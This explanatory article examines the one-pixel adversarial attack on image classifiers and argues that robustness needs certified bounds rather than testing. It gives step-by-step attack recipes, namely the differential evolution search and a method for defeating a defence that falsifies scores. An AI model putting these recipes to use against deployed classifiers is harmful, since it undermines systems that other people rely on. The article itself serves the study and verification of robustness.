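# The one-pixel attack and why neural networks must be certified by bounds, not by exhaustive testing

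## Adversarial examples and what it means to check a network

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a set of animals and vehicles. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the network gives a wrong answer. A person would still label the changed picture correctly, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes this condition in its definition. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel.

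Before relying on a network, people may want to know whether adversarial examples exist close to the pictures it will handle. Testing the network on every altered picture would answer this, but there are almost always far too many to test. Researchers in neural network verification instead look for proofs that each cover a whole set of altered pictures.

### From a picture to a margin

A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so the image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software then divides by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) represents such an image as a point in [0,1]³⁰⁷², a box with 3,072 dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has this format. The handwritten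 digits of MNIST, another standard collection, are greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers.

The network passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and then applies a simple bend, for instance replacing every negative number by zero. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Write s(x, k) for the score of class k on image x, and c for the correct class. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

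m(x) = s(x, c) − max { s(x, k) : k ≠ c }

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −0.7 for "ship". Its margin is 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9, and the answer is right as long as the margin is positive. If altering the photograph lowers the cat score by 0.5 and raises the dog score by 0.5, the margin falls to −0.1 and the answer becomes "dog". The size of the margin means little on its own, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any answer.

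### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found and named adversarial examples in deep networks. Starting from a correctly classified image, they used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer while keeping every pixel value in its permitted range. Networks with test errors of 1.5 to 1.9% on MNIST fell to 0% accuracy under these tiny distortions. Random noise of similar size caused errors on less than 1% of images.

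On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell some of the altered images from the originals. The same altered image also often fooled networks that had a different structure or had been trained on different pictures, so the errors were hard to explain as accidents of one training run.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise mainly because deep networks behave too linearly, whereas early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. They started from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, the margin of such a model is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Adding a change η to the image, with no entry larger than ε, changes the margin by w·η. An attacker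 who wants the largest possible drop moves every value by the full ε, against the sign of its weight. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is a, the margin falls by εan.

The limit ε stays the same for images of any size, while the drop grows in proportion to n. Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, every weight has size 0.05, and each value can move by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record. Moving one value changes the margin by about 0.0002, but moving all of them can lower it by 0.05 × 3,072 / 255, or about 0.60. On a 28×28 greyscale image, weights of the same size would give a drop of only about 0.15.

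Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's training error would respond to a small increase in each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. That change is large and visible, but they argued that it was acceptable because people can still read the digits easily. They also showed an example in which a change of 0.007 per value was enough to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, misclassify an image.

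The success of such a crude method is good evidence that small changes can add up in deep networks too. But the evidence is against the strict form of the explanation, in which an image and its adversarial copy lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested it on networks made of many linear pieces. They computed every point where the straight line from a test image to its adversarial copy passes from one piece to another. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The slopes along the line also differed from the slope at the starting image by more than 250% on average. So the networks were not even approximately linear over that distance, yet the attack worked despite being designed on the assumption that they were.

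Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can erase. A further explanation is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that faint activations of many unrelated features can add up to a strong false signal for one feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, favour superposition but acknowledge that there is "no widely accepted explanation". Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combined the two explanations in a toy model with 100 features, 70 of them deliberately faint. Training on adversarial examples made the model drop exactly those 70. The model only had to reconstruct its input, a very different task from classifying photographs.

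A tester does not need to settle what causes adversarial examples. Every step of a network's computation is arithmetic, so whether the network classifies a particular set of images correctly has a definite answer.

### Local robustness

To ask the question precisely, the tester first fixes a perturbation set: all the altered versions of one input x that the network must classify correctly. Call it S(x). The network is locally robust at x if its answer stays correct over the whole set, which is the same as requiring

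min { m(z) : z ∈ S(x) } > 0

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition as its definition. The condition must hold for every member of S(x), so one altered image with a margin of zero or less refutes it. Finding positive margins for a million altered images does not prove it if S(x) contains others that were not checked.

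Most work on verification takes S(x) to be an ℓ∞ ball, the set of all images in which no colour value differs from the original by more than ε. All 3,072 values may change at once. A pixel budget instead limits how many pixels may change and lets each of those take any colour. Deng and colleagues count by pixel, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel uses one unit of the budget. With a budget of one, S(x) is the one-pixel neighbourhood of x.

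Neither the one-pixel neighbourhood nor a small ℓ∞ ball contains the other. Turning one black pixel white stays within a budget of one pixel but falls outside every ℓ∞ ball with ε below 1. Raising all 3,072 values by 1/255 stays within a small ℓ∞ ball but changes all 1,024 pixels, which exceeds any budget of fewer pixels. An ℓ∞ ball is a single box, whereas the one-pixel neighbourhood is made up of 1,024 three-dimensional boxes, one per pixel, that meet only at the original image. The midpoint of two images in the neighbourhood usually has two changed pixels, so it lies outside the neighbourhood.

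Suppose the linear model from above, with its weights of size 0.05, gives an image a margin of 0.5. Over the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 1/255, the margin can fall by 0.60, to −0.10, provided that no value is already at the end of its range, so the model is not robust there. Over the one-pixel neighbourhood, only three values can change, each by at most 1, so the margin can fall by no more than 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 and the answer stays right. The model withstands one-pixel changes because its weights are evenly spread, which ordinary training does not guarantee in a deep network.

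### Why test accuracy does not answer the question

Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images kept out of training. Measuring it samples the margin at only one point in each perturbation set, the test image itself.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that networks with nearly the same test accuracy can differ widely in certified robustness. They trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Accuracy on the test images averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they ran a verification program on 100 test images to look for certificates, which are proofs of local robustness for one input and one perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.007, less than two of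 the 255 brightness steps, the program certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks.

Le and Cao stopped each training run once accuracy reached 99.4%, which partly explains why the accuracies were nearly equal. The program also had only five minutes per image, so it may have failed to certify some images because it ran out of time. Some of the difference in certificates between networks could therefore come from how easy the networks are to verify. Even so, a buyer could not have told from the accuracy figures which of the ten networks had certificates for most of its images and which had few.

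Local robustness concerns only one input at a time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers would like to know about a network's robustness over all the "relevant" perturbation sets, but no formal description of these sets exists. In practice, designers use the sets around the images in a test collection.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People often call neural networks black boxes, meaning either that the observer does not know the internals or that the observer knows them but cannot understand them. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) includes both meanings in its definition. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, similarly distinguishes proprietary models from models too complicated for a human to comprehend, and adds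 that some are both.

A company that rents a classifier over the internet has black-box access. It can submit images and read the answers, so everything it learns about the network comes from a finite number of queries. A researcher who has the same network's weights has white-box access, but may understand the network no better than the company does, since nobody can put into words what a few million weights mean. But each weight is a definite number, and the order of the multiplications and additions is fully specified. The researcher can therefore calculate an upper limit on a sum without knowing what the sum represents, just as calculating the limit of 0.15 above did not require knowing what the linear model had learned.

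When a network's weights are available, we can prove things about it without understanding how it works. People sometimes argue that trying inputs is the only way to check these networks because no one understands them, but this confuses not understanding a network with not having access to its weights. The argument is reasonable when the weights are unavailable.

### Sampling, certifying and attacking

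A tester can draw altered images from S(x), at random or on a grid, and record whether the network classifies each one correctly. This estimates how common errors are in the set, and the estimate can be close to zero even when errors exist. In the linear model with a margin of 0.5, randomly moving each value up or down by 1/255 typically shifts the margin by about 0.011, because the changes mostly cancel. A wrong answer requires a shift of more than 0.5, about 46 times as large, which no realistic number of random draws would produce. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can produce it in a single step.

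Deep networks show the same gap, as the 2013 comparison between random noise and deliberate distortion indicated. Testing on a grid can also miss what happens between the grid points. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, tracing its output along a line of possible positions of the other aircraft. In one stretch of the line, every sampled point gave "weak left", but an exact computation found a region of "strong left" within it.

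Certifying means computing a lower bound on the margin over all of S(x). If the bound is positive, local robustness holds for every input in the set, including those never tested, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains. If it is zero or negative, the network may fail somewhere in the set, or the bound may be too pessimistic. Szegedy and colleagues described an early form of this idea in 2013, showing that a small enough limit on how much each layer can magnify a change guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a given distance.

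An attack is a directed search for one member of S(x) with a margin of zero or less. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues note that attacks often expose non-robust cases quickly and that proving no counterexample exists is harder, so it makes sense to attack a network before trying to certify it.

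## Running the one-pixel attack

The one-pixel attack searches for an adversarial example among the images that differ from the original in one pixel, using only black-box access. The attacker submits altered images, reads the probability the network gives each class, and uses these probabilities to choose which images to submit next. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) described the method in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* and tested it on four networks. A journal version followed in 2019.

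The attack needs the class probabilities. Most classifiers compute these from their scores, keeping the classes in the same order and making the probabilities add up to 100%. An attacker who sees only the winning class cannot run the attack, because the search depends on knowing whether a failed attempt came closer than the one before. For this reason, Su and colleagues call it a "semi-black-box" attack.

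### An earlier single-pixel experiment

A year before, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) had asked in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* whether changing a single pixel could make a network misclassify an image. They called a pixel critical if some change to it alone caused a misclassification. They first rescaled the images so that the colour values ran from a negative limit to a positive one. Then they picked pixels at random and replaced each colour value with +p or −p, keeping its sign. With p = 1, a pixel with values 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9 becomes 1, −1 and 1.

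They tried p = 1, 5, 10 and 100 on 1,000 test images from each of several collections, counting only images the network had classified correctly. They ran half as many random trials per image as it had pixels, so 512 for CIFAR-10. With p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels they tried on CIFAR-10 were critical. But a value of 100 is far outside the range of any real image, so this figure does not apply to the one-pixel neighbourhood. Critical pixels were rarer on MNIST, where most pixels are background, and on a collection of larger photographs. For ImageNet, they changed 50 pixels at a time.

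To stay within the permitted colours, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan switched to a greedy search that changes more pixels. It starts from a random 10% of the pixels and temporarily changes each one to see how far the correct class's probability falls. It then alters the most effective pixels, searches small squares around them in the next round, and stops when the network's answer is wrong. On ImageNet, this changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average.

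Su and colleagues say the 2016 paper was the only earlier work they knew of that mentioned one-pixel changes, and that it gave no quantitative results for such changes. The paper did plot success rates for single pixels, although many of those changes used impossible colours. Su and colleagues contributed a directed search for a single pixel and measured how often it succeeded.

### The search, step by step

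A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. For a targeted attack on image x, the problem is to choose a change e that will

maximise p(x + e, target) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1

where p is the probability of the target class and ‖e‖₀ is the number of pixels that e changes.

Each candidate solution is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column x, its row y, and its new red, green and blue values. For example, (16, 17, 255, 0, 125) changes the pixel in column 16, row 17 to a strong pink. If the attack may change three pixels, each candidate contains three such lists.

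Su and colleagues search over these candidates with differential evolution, a general optimisation method that keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the differences between existing ones. It needs no gradients, so it works without access to the weights and even on networks that have no usable gradient. For a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 image, the steps are:

1. Draw 400 candidates. Columns and rows come from a uniform distribution between 1 and 32, and colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
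2. Apply each candidate to a fresh copy of the original image, submit the copy, and record the probability of the target class. This probability is the candidate's fitness.
3. For each place i in the population, pick three different candidates at random and combine them into a child.
4. Submit the child's image. If its fitness is higher than that of candidate i, the child takes place i. Otherwise candidate i stays.
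5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target class exceeds 90%.

Because a child can replace only the candidate in its own place, one good candidate cannot take over the population at once, and different pixels can stay under consideration for many generations. Su and colleagues leave out crossover, a step in many forms of differential evolution in which the child keeps some of the numbers of the candidate it could replace.

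On ImageNet they ran an untargeted attack directly. The search used the probability of the correct class as its fitness, tried to lower it, and stopped early once it fell below 5%. Lowering this probability does not always change the predicted class. If "cat" falls from 60% to 30%, the attack succeeds only if some other class now has more than 30%.

The description of the attack doesn't specify how to handle colour values outside the range from 0 to 255, or pixel positions that are fractions or lie outside the image. About a third of the initial colour values fall outside the range because the normal distribution is so wide, and later updates can produce invalid positions. The natural choice is to round positions and move any number outside its range to the nearest limit. About one in six of the initial colour values then becomes exactly 0 and another one in six becomes 255, so the search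 begins with many extreme colours.

### One update in numbers

The child for place i comes from the formula

child = r1 + F × (r2 − r3)

where r1, r2 and r3 are the three randomly chosen candidates and F, the scale factor, is 0.5. The table works through one invented case.

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| r2 | 18 | 9 | 250 | 10 | 130 |
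| r3 | 10 | 15 | 110 | 90 | 60 |
| r2 − r3 | 8 | −6 | 140 | −80 | 70 |
| Half the difference | 4 | −3 | 70 | −40 | 35 |
| Child | 16 | 17 | 270 | 0 | 125 |

Red cannot exceed 255, so the child becomes (16, 17, 255, 0, 125). Suppose painting this pixel on a photograph of a cat raises the probability of "dog" to 19%, while candidate i gives 12%. The child then replaces candidate i. If the child had given 11%, the attacker would have discarded it and kept candidate i.

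The step size adjusts automatically. Early on, the candidates are scattered across the image, so the differences between them are large and children land far from their parents. As the population gathers around a few promising pixels and colours, the differences shrink and the search makes finer changes.

In two earlier versions of the paper, the formula has a plus sign, r1 + F × (r2 + r3), as does any code copied from them. The latest version has a minus sign, as in standard differential evolution. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the search would work badly with it. In the example above, the child would be (26, 32, 380, 90, 185), at the bottom edge of the image and with far too much red. On average, the plus sign doubles every number, so a population that had settled on column 20 would produce children in column 40 of an image with only 32 columns.

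### What the attack achieved

On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues attacked three networks: the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. All three are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. For each network, they attacked 500 randomly selected images from a version of the test set hosted by Kaggle, the data science competition site. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if at least one worked. They later attacked retrained networks on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only images that the networks classified correctly. On ImageNet, they attacked AlexNet, an older network, using images resized to 227×227 pixels.

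The figures below come from the latest version of the paper.

| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 57.3% |
| Untargeted success, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% | – |
| Targeted success, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% | – |
| Untargeted success, original CIFAR-10 | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% | – |
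| Targeted success, original CIFAR-10 | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% | – |
| Untargeted success, ImageNet | – | – | – | 16.04% |
| Average queries per adversarial image | 16,000 | 12,400 | 20,000 | 25,600 |
| Average change per colour value, out of 255 | 123 | 133 | 145 | 158 |
| Random search, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% | – |

A targeted success rate of about 20% means that the attack could move an average Kaggle image into about two of the nine wrong classes. It turned cats into dogs much more easily than into automobiles. For most pairs of classes it worked about equally often in both directions, but on the original test set, for example, ships often became airplanes while airplanes seldom became ships. On AllConv, the attack could move one photograph of a dog into all nine wrong classes, each with a probability of nearly 100%.

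Goodfellow and colleagues attributed networks' sensitivity to small changes in many values adding up. Su and colleagues suggested that this accumulation might not be needed to explain the sensitivity, since changing one pixel was often enough. However, the one-pixel attack changes three values by about half their full range, so it can succeed for a different reason from the fast gradient sign method, even on the same network. The one-pixel results do show that deep networks do not always spread their sensitivity evenly the way the linear model in the previous section did.

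### Why the Kaggle figures are so much higher

The success rates on Kaggle images are two to three times those on the original test set, partly because some of the Kaggle images are degraded. Su and colleagues report that the collection contains 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or marked with random bad pixels. They chose it to imitate noisy conditions in practice. A network usually classifies a degraded image by a smaller margin, so a single pixel can more easily change the answer.

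The Kaggle test also included images that the network already misclassified. It is unclear from the paper whether these counted as successes automatically or only if the attack changed the network's answer. If they counted automatically, and the networks misclassified Kaggle images at the rates implied by the first row of the table, excluding the misclassified images would lower the three success rates to between 56% and 68%, still far above the rates on the original test set. The networks probably made more errors than that on degraded images, so the effect could be larger, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

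The different ways of counting success explain very little of it. Su and colleagues tried both methods on the original test set. Combining nine targeted attacks gave success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% on 300 images, while direct untargeted attacks gave 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% on 500. They had also made small changes to two of the networks and retrained all three, which may account for some of the difference.

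The figures on the original test set are better for judging whether a network is robust, because an adversarial example has to start from an image that the network classifies correctly, and only that test guarantees this. Those figures also correspond to whole numbers of images out of the stated 500 (22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% are 113, 176 and 157 images). None of the three Kaggle rates does.

The tests do not show which kind of network best withstands the attack. The attack succeeded least often against VGG16 on the Kaggle images and against AllConv on the original ones. Each result also describes one particular trained network, and another random seed might have given a different ranking, as with Le and Cao's certificates.

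### Why the headline number keeps changing

People quote several success rates for the one-pixel attack. Each is the average of the Kaggle-type results for the three CIFAR-10 networks, taken from a different version of the paper.

| Version | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 | Average in the abstract | Early stop when the target class exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 73.80% | 73.04% | 66.08% | 70.97% | 99% |
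| Later preprint | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | 68.36% | 50% |
| Latest text | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% | 67.97% | 90% |

The journal abstract also gives 67.97%. In the November 2017 version, Su and colleagues described the images only as coming from the CIFAR-10 test set, so readers had no reason to suspect that the images were degraded. The attack ran for up to 75 generations in that version and up to 100 in the later ones.

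The average probability that the networks gave to the wrong class fell much further, from 97.47% in the first of these abstracts to 74.03% in the last. This figure depends heavily on when the search stops. An attack that continues until the target class reaches 99% will produce very confident errors. On the original test set, the search stopped as soon as the target class became more probable than the original class, and the average was 54 to 60%. A longer search might have pushed the probability higher.

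The ImageNet result is less clear. The latest text reports a success rate of 16.04% on 105 images, but 16 successes would be 15.24% and 17 would be 16.19%. The later preprint gives 16.04% in its abstract but 41.23% on 600 images in its body. The 41.23% figure is close to AlexNet's ordinary error rate of about 43%, so it may largely reflect images that the network misclassified before the attack. The 16.04% figure is safer to quote, as a rough estimate from a small sample.

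When the attacks on AlexNet succeeded, the winning wrong class had an average probability of only 22.91%. Su and colleagues take this low confidence to mean that the attacks made the output nearly uniform over the 1,000 classes, but the winning class's average was more than 200 times the 0.1% that a uniform distribution would give it.

### Queries and colour

A full run with 400 candidates and 100 generations takes about 40,000 queries. Successful runs used fewer on average, from 12,400 on NiN (31 generations) to 25,600 on AlexNet (64 generations). An untargeted result on the Kaggle images required up to nine runs, or up to about 360,000 queries if the attack failed for every target. This is practical for someone who has the network on their own computer. A company that rents a classifier might have to pay for each query or run into a limit on queries.

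The attack on AlexNet had the same maximum number of queries as the attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, although its 227×227 ImageNet images have about 50 times as many pixels. Its lower success rate may therefore partly reflect a less thorough search. Su and colleagues expected more generations or a larger population to raise the success rates on all the networks.

The attack makes large changes to the few pixels it alters. On average, each colour value of the chosen pixel moved by 123 to 158 out of 255, or roughly half to three-fifths of the full range. A person can sometimes see the changed pixel on a 32×32 image, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan noticed in their own examples, but the change does not make one object look like another.

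### Three and five pixels

The attack succeeds more often when it can change more pixels. The November 2017 version has the cleanest comparison, because Su and colleagues tested one, three and five pixels on the same network, AllConv. Untargeted success rose from 73.8% to 82.0% and then 87.3%. Targeted success, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, rose more, from 23.46% to 35.52% and then 42.78%.

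In the latest version, untargeted success is 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five. These figures are hard to compare because, according to the table's caption, the first is for AllConv and the second is for NiN. On a single network, the best possible five-pixel attack succeeds at least as often as the best three-pixel attack, since every image within a budget of three pixels is also within a budget of five. An actual search can still do worse with five pixels, because it has to choose 25 numbers instead of 15 and, with the same number of queries, can miss solutions that exist.

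Attacks that change more pixels have even higher success rates. Su and colleagues quote about 98% for the greedy search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, which changed 30 to 33 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image on average, and 91 to 94% for the fast gradient sign method, which changes all 1,024. These figures come from other experiments, so only the large differences from the one-pixel results are informative.

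### Was the evolutionary search needed?

To test whether differential evolution helped, Su and colleagues compared it with random search, which picks a random pixel, gives it a random colour and checks whether the network's answer changes. On the Kaggle images, random search succeeded on 49.70% of images for AllConv, 41.72% for NiN and 15.57% for VGG16. Differential evolution's success rates were 19, 30 and 48 percentage points higher, respectively.

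How much of this advantage came from the method depends on how many queries random search used, and the paper gives two incompatible figures. It first reports 100 attempts per image for random search. It then reports 80,000 evaluations for both methods, although the stated population and number of generations would allow only 40,000.

The first account fits the results better. Suppose an image has only one vulnerable pixel, and a tenth of all colours at that pixel cause an error. A random attempt succeeds about once in 10,000 tries, so 100 attempts would find an error about 1% of the time and 80,000 almost always would. If random search really had 80,000 attempts on VGG16, almost all the many extra images on which differential evolution succeeded would need to have even fewer combinations of pixel and colour that cause an error, which is possible but a lot to assume.

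If random search had only 100 attempts, the comparison does not show that differential evolution is better for a given number of queries. Changing the answer on nearly half of the images with 100 random guesses would mean that vulnerable pixels and colours were common in those images. The Kaggle set's degraded and already misclassified images would also have helped random search, and Su and colleagues did not report the same comparison on the original test set.

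### Later attacks

Newer methods are mostly designed to succeed with fewer queries. Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps a single set of altered pixels instead of a population. At each step it moves some of the alterations to other pixels, or gives them new colours, and keeps the result if it brings the network closer to an error. It uses only the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 255.

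If an attacker changes one pixel and uses only the eight extreme colours, a 32×32 image has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 altered versions. Differential evolution used more queries than that on average for each of the three CIFAR-10 networks, so trying every extreme colour at every pixel would take fewer queries. However, this search misses errors that occur only at intermediate colours.

OPPSLA, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, tries the same extreme colours in a better order. It uses program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that does a job well. The attack starts as a template with blanks for conditions, such as conditions on a pixel's colour or on how far the last attempt lowered the correct class's probability. These conditions determine which nearby pixels and colours the attack tries next and which it postpones. OPPSLA fills in the blanks by testing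 many versions on training images and favouring those that need few queries. The finished program then works on new images and can work on other networks. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen found that it often needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks, not counting the queries spent finding the program.

GreedyPixel, published by Wang and colleagues in 2025, also works pixel by pixel. It uses a second network, whose weights the attacker knows, to rank the pixels by how much they are likely to matter. It then goes through them in that order, trying several small colour changes at each one and keeping the most damaging. Because it can change many pixels slightly, rather than just one, its success rates don't measure a network's robustness to a one-pixel change.

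In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 and found that differential evolution still dominates the field. They criticise the studies for relying too much on small, simple collections of images and for measuring success inconsistently. Their opening claim that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification" goes further than the original results, in which the attack failed on about two-thirds or more of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

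Results from different studies are also hard to compare because a "one-pixel attack" can use any number of queries. Torchattacks, a software library of ready-made attacks, includes a version with a default population of 10 and 10 steps. With those settings, a tester makes roughly 100 queries per image, about as many as the random search may have used, and will probably miss many errors that the full attack would find.

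## What a successful or failed attack shows

On the original CIFAR-10 test images, Su and colleagues changed the AllConv network's answer on 113 of 500 correctly classified images. This proves that the network is not robust to one-pixel changes on those 113 images, and anyone who has an altered image can confirm the result with one query. The search found no adversarial example for the other 387, but whether the network is robust on them remains unknown because the search tried only a small part of each one-pixel neighbourhood.

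One successful attack therefore proves that a network is not robust at an input, but failed attacks, however many, do not prove that it is. Researchers often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The share on which the network is locally robust cannot be higher than this, but it can be much lower. In Su and colleagues' sample, AllConv is robust to one-pixel changes on at most 77.4% of the images, and a better search could only lower that figure. Their random search, for example, missed many images on which differential evolution succeeded.

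*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that an average, such as a robust accuracy of 90%, gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. It proposes an audit in which the tester adds or modifies training examples and then looks for the inputs on which the trained network is weakest. If such a search finds an adversarial example inside a certified perturbation set, the certificate is wrong, perhaps because of a programming error.

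### Defences that passed their own tests

People who propose a defence usually test it by attacking the defended network. A white-box attack normally follows the gradient, the slope of the margin with respect to each input value. If a defence makes this slope flat, random or undefined, the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven made the gradients useless to an attacker in this way. They got around six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

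Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they studied. Many of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, but had not tailored them well enough. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a similar result for AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein ran on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original figure, often by more than 10 percentage points.

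This still happens. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which aims to stop attacks that rely on a network's scores, as the one-pixel attack does. AAA leaves the network's answer alone but changes the scores, so that the attacker sees a false margin. In its first version, a true margin m becomes

2⌊m/τ⌋τ + τ − m

where τ is a constant and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With τ = 1, a true margin of 0.9 appears as 0.1, and a true margin of 0.6 appears as 0.4. An attacker who has lowered the margin from 0.9 to 0.6 sees it rise, and discards the change that was working.

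An attacker who knows about this can look for changes that raise the reported margin. After a reviewer's comments exposed the weakness, a second version of the defense made the reported margin move the right way in some stretches and the wrong way in others. Fu and colleagues defeated that version with an attack that alternates between lowering and raising the reported margin, switching direction whenever it makes no progress for a set number of steps. On ImageNet, the defended network's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

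AAA never changes an answer, so the defended network has the same adversarial examples as the undefended one. The 61.7% measured how well the defence misled one kind of search. The same is true of the replacement that Fu and colleagues propose, which adds jumps to the reported margin so that neither direction is reliable. They acknowledge that it doesn't affect attacks that use only the winning class. Such a defence may still be useful for slowing attacks down, but it can't make a network locally robust.

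Testing of defences has only partly improved. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence that tries to turn altered images back into natural ones, but its designers tested it only against the attack that had broken an earlier defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences under adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. These attacks easily bypassed a defence called SAC, while another, PAD, withstood them. PAD's survival shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed, and someone may yet find a better one.

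A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the network. *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) measured how well an AI agent could break published defences by itself. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written like homework exercises, but only 9 of 51 written as real research code. The paper attributes the difference to the complications of real code. Current agents would probably break more of these defences, even though the defences are no weaker than before.

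### How one pixel reaches the output

In a convolutional layer, a 3×3 filter computes each number in a new grid from a 3×3 square of the previous one, so changing one pixel affects nine positions in the new grid. The part of the image that a number depends on is called its receptive field, and it grows with every layer. Pooling layers make it grow faster by shrinking the grid, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 square.

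We can use Su and colleagues' description of VGG16 to work out how far a change to a pixel near the centre can spread. This assumes the usual padding at the edges, which keeps each convolution's output the same size as its input.

| Point in the network | Size of grid | Positions the pixel can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 32×32 | 1×1 |
| After convolution 1 | 32×32 | 3×3 |
| After convolution 2 | 32×32 | 5×5 |
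| After first pooling | 16×16 | 3×3 |
| After convolution 4 | 16×16 | 7×7 |
| After second pooling | 8×8 | 4×4 |
| After convolution 6 | 8×8 | 8×8 |

The pixel can affect every position in the grid after six of the thirteen convolutions, while a corner pixel needs eight. These are only limits on where a change can go. The change may become very small on the way, or disappear in a pooling layer because another number in the square is larger.

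Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, ran the original and the altered image through a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, and subtracted one set of internal values from the other. Each layer has many filters, so they took either the largest or the average difference at each position and called the result a propagation map.

In a successful attack, the change started in one spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. In some failed attacks, the change had almost disappeared by the last layer. In others, it spread as strongly as in the successful attack. In one of these, the network's confidence that a picture showed a horse fell from 99% to 52%, but in another, its confidence that a picture showed an airplane fell only from 100% to 99%.

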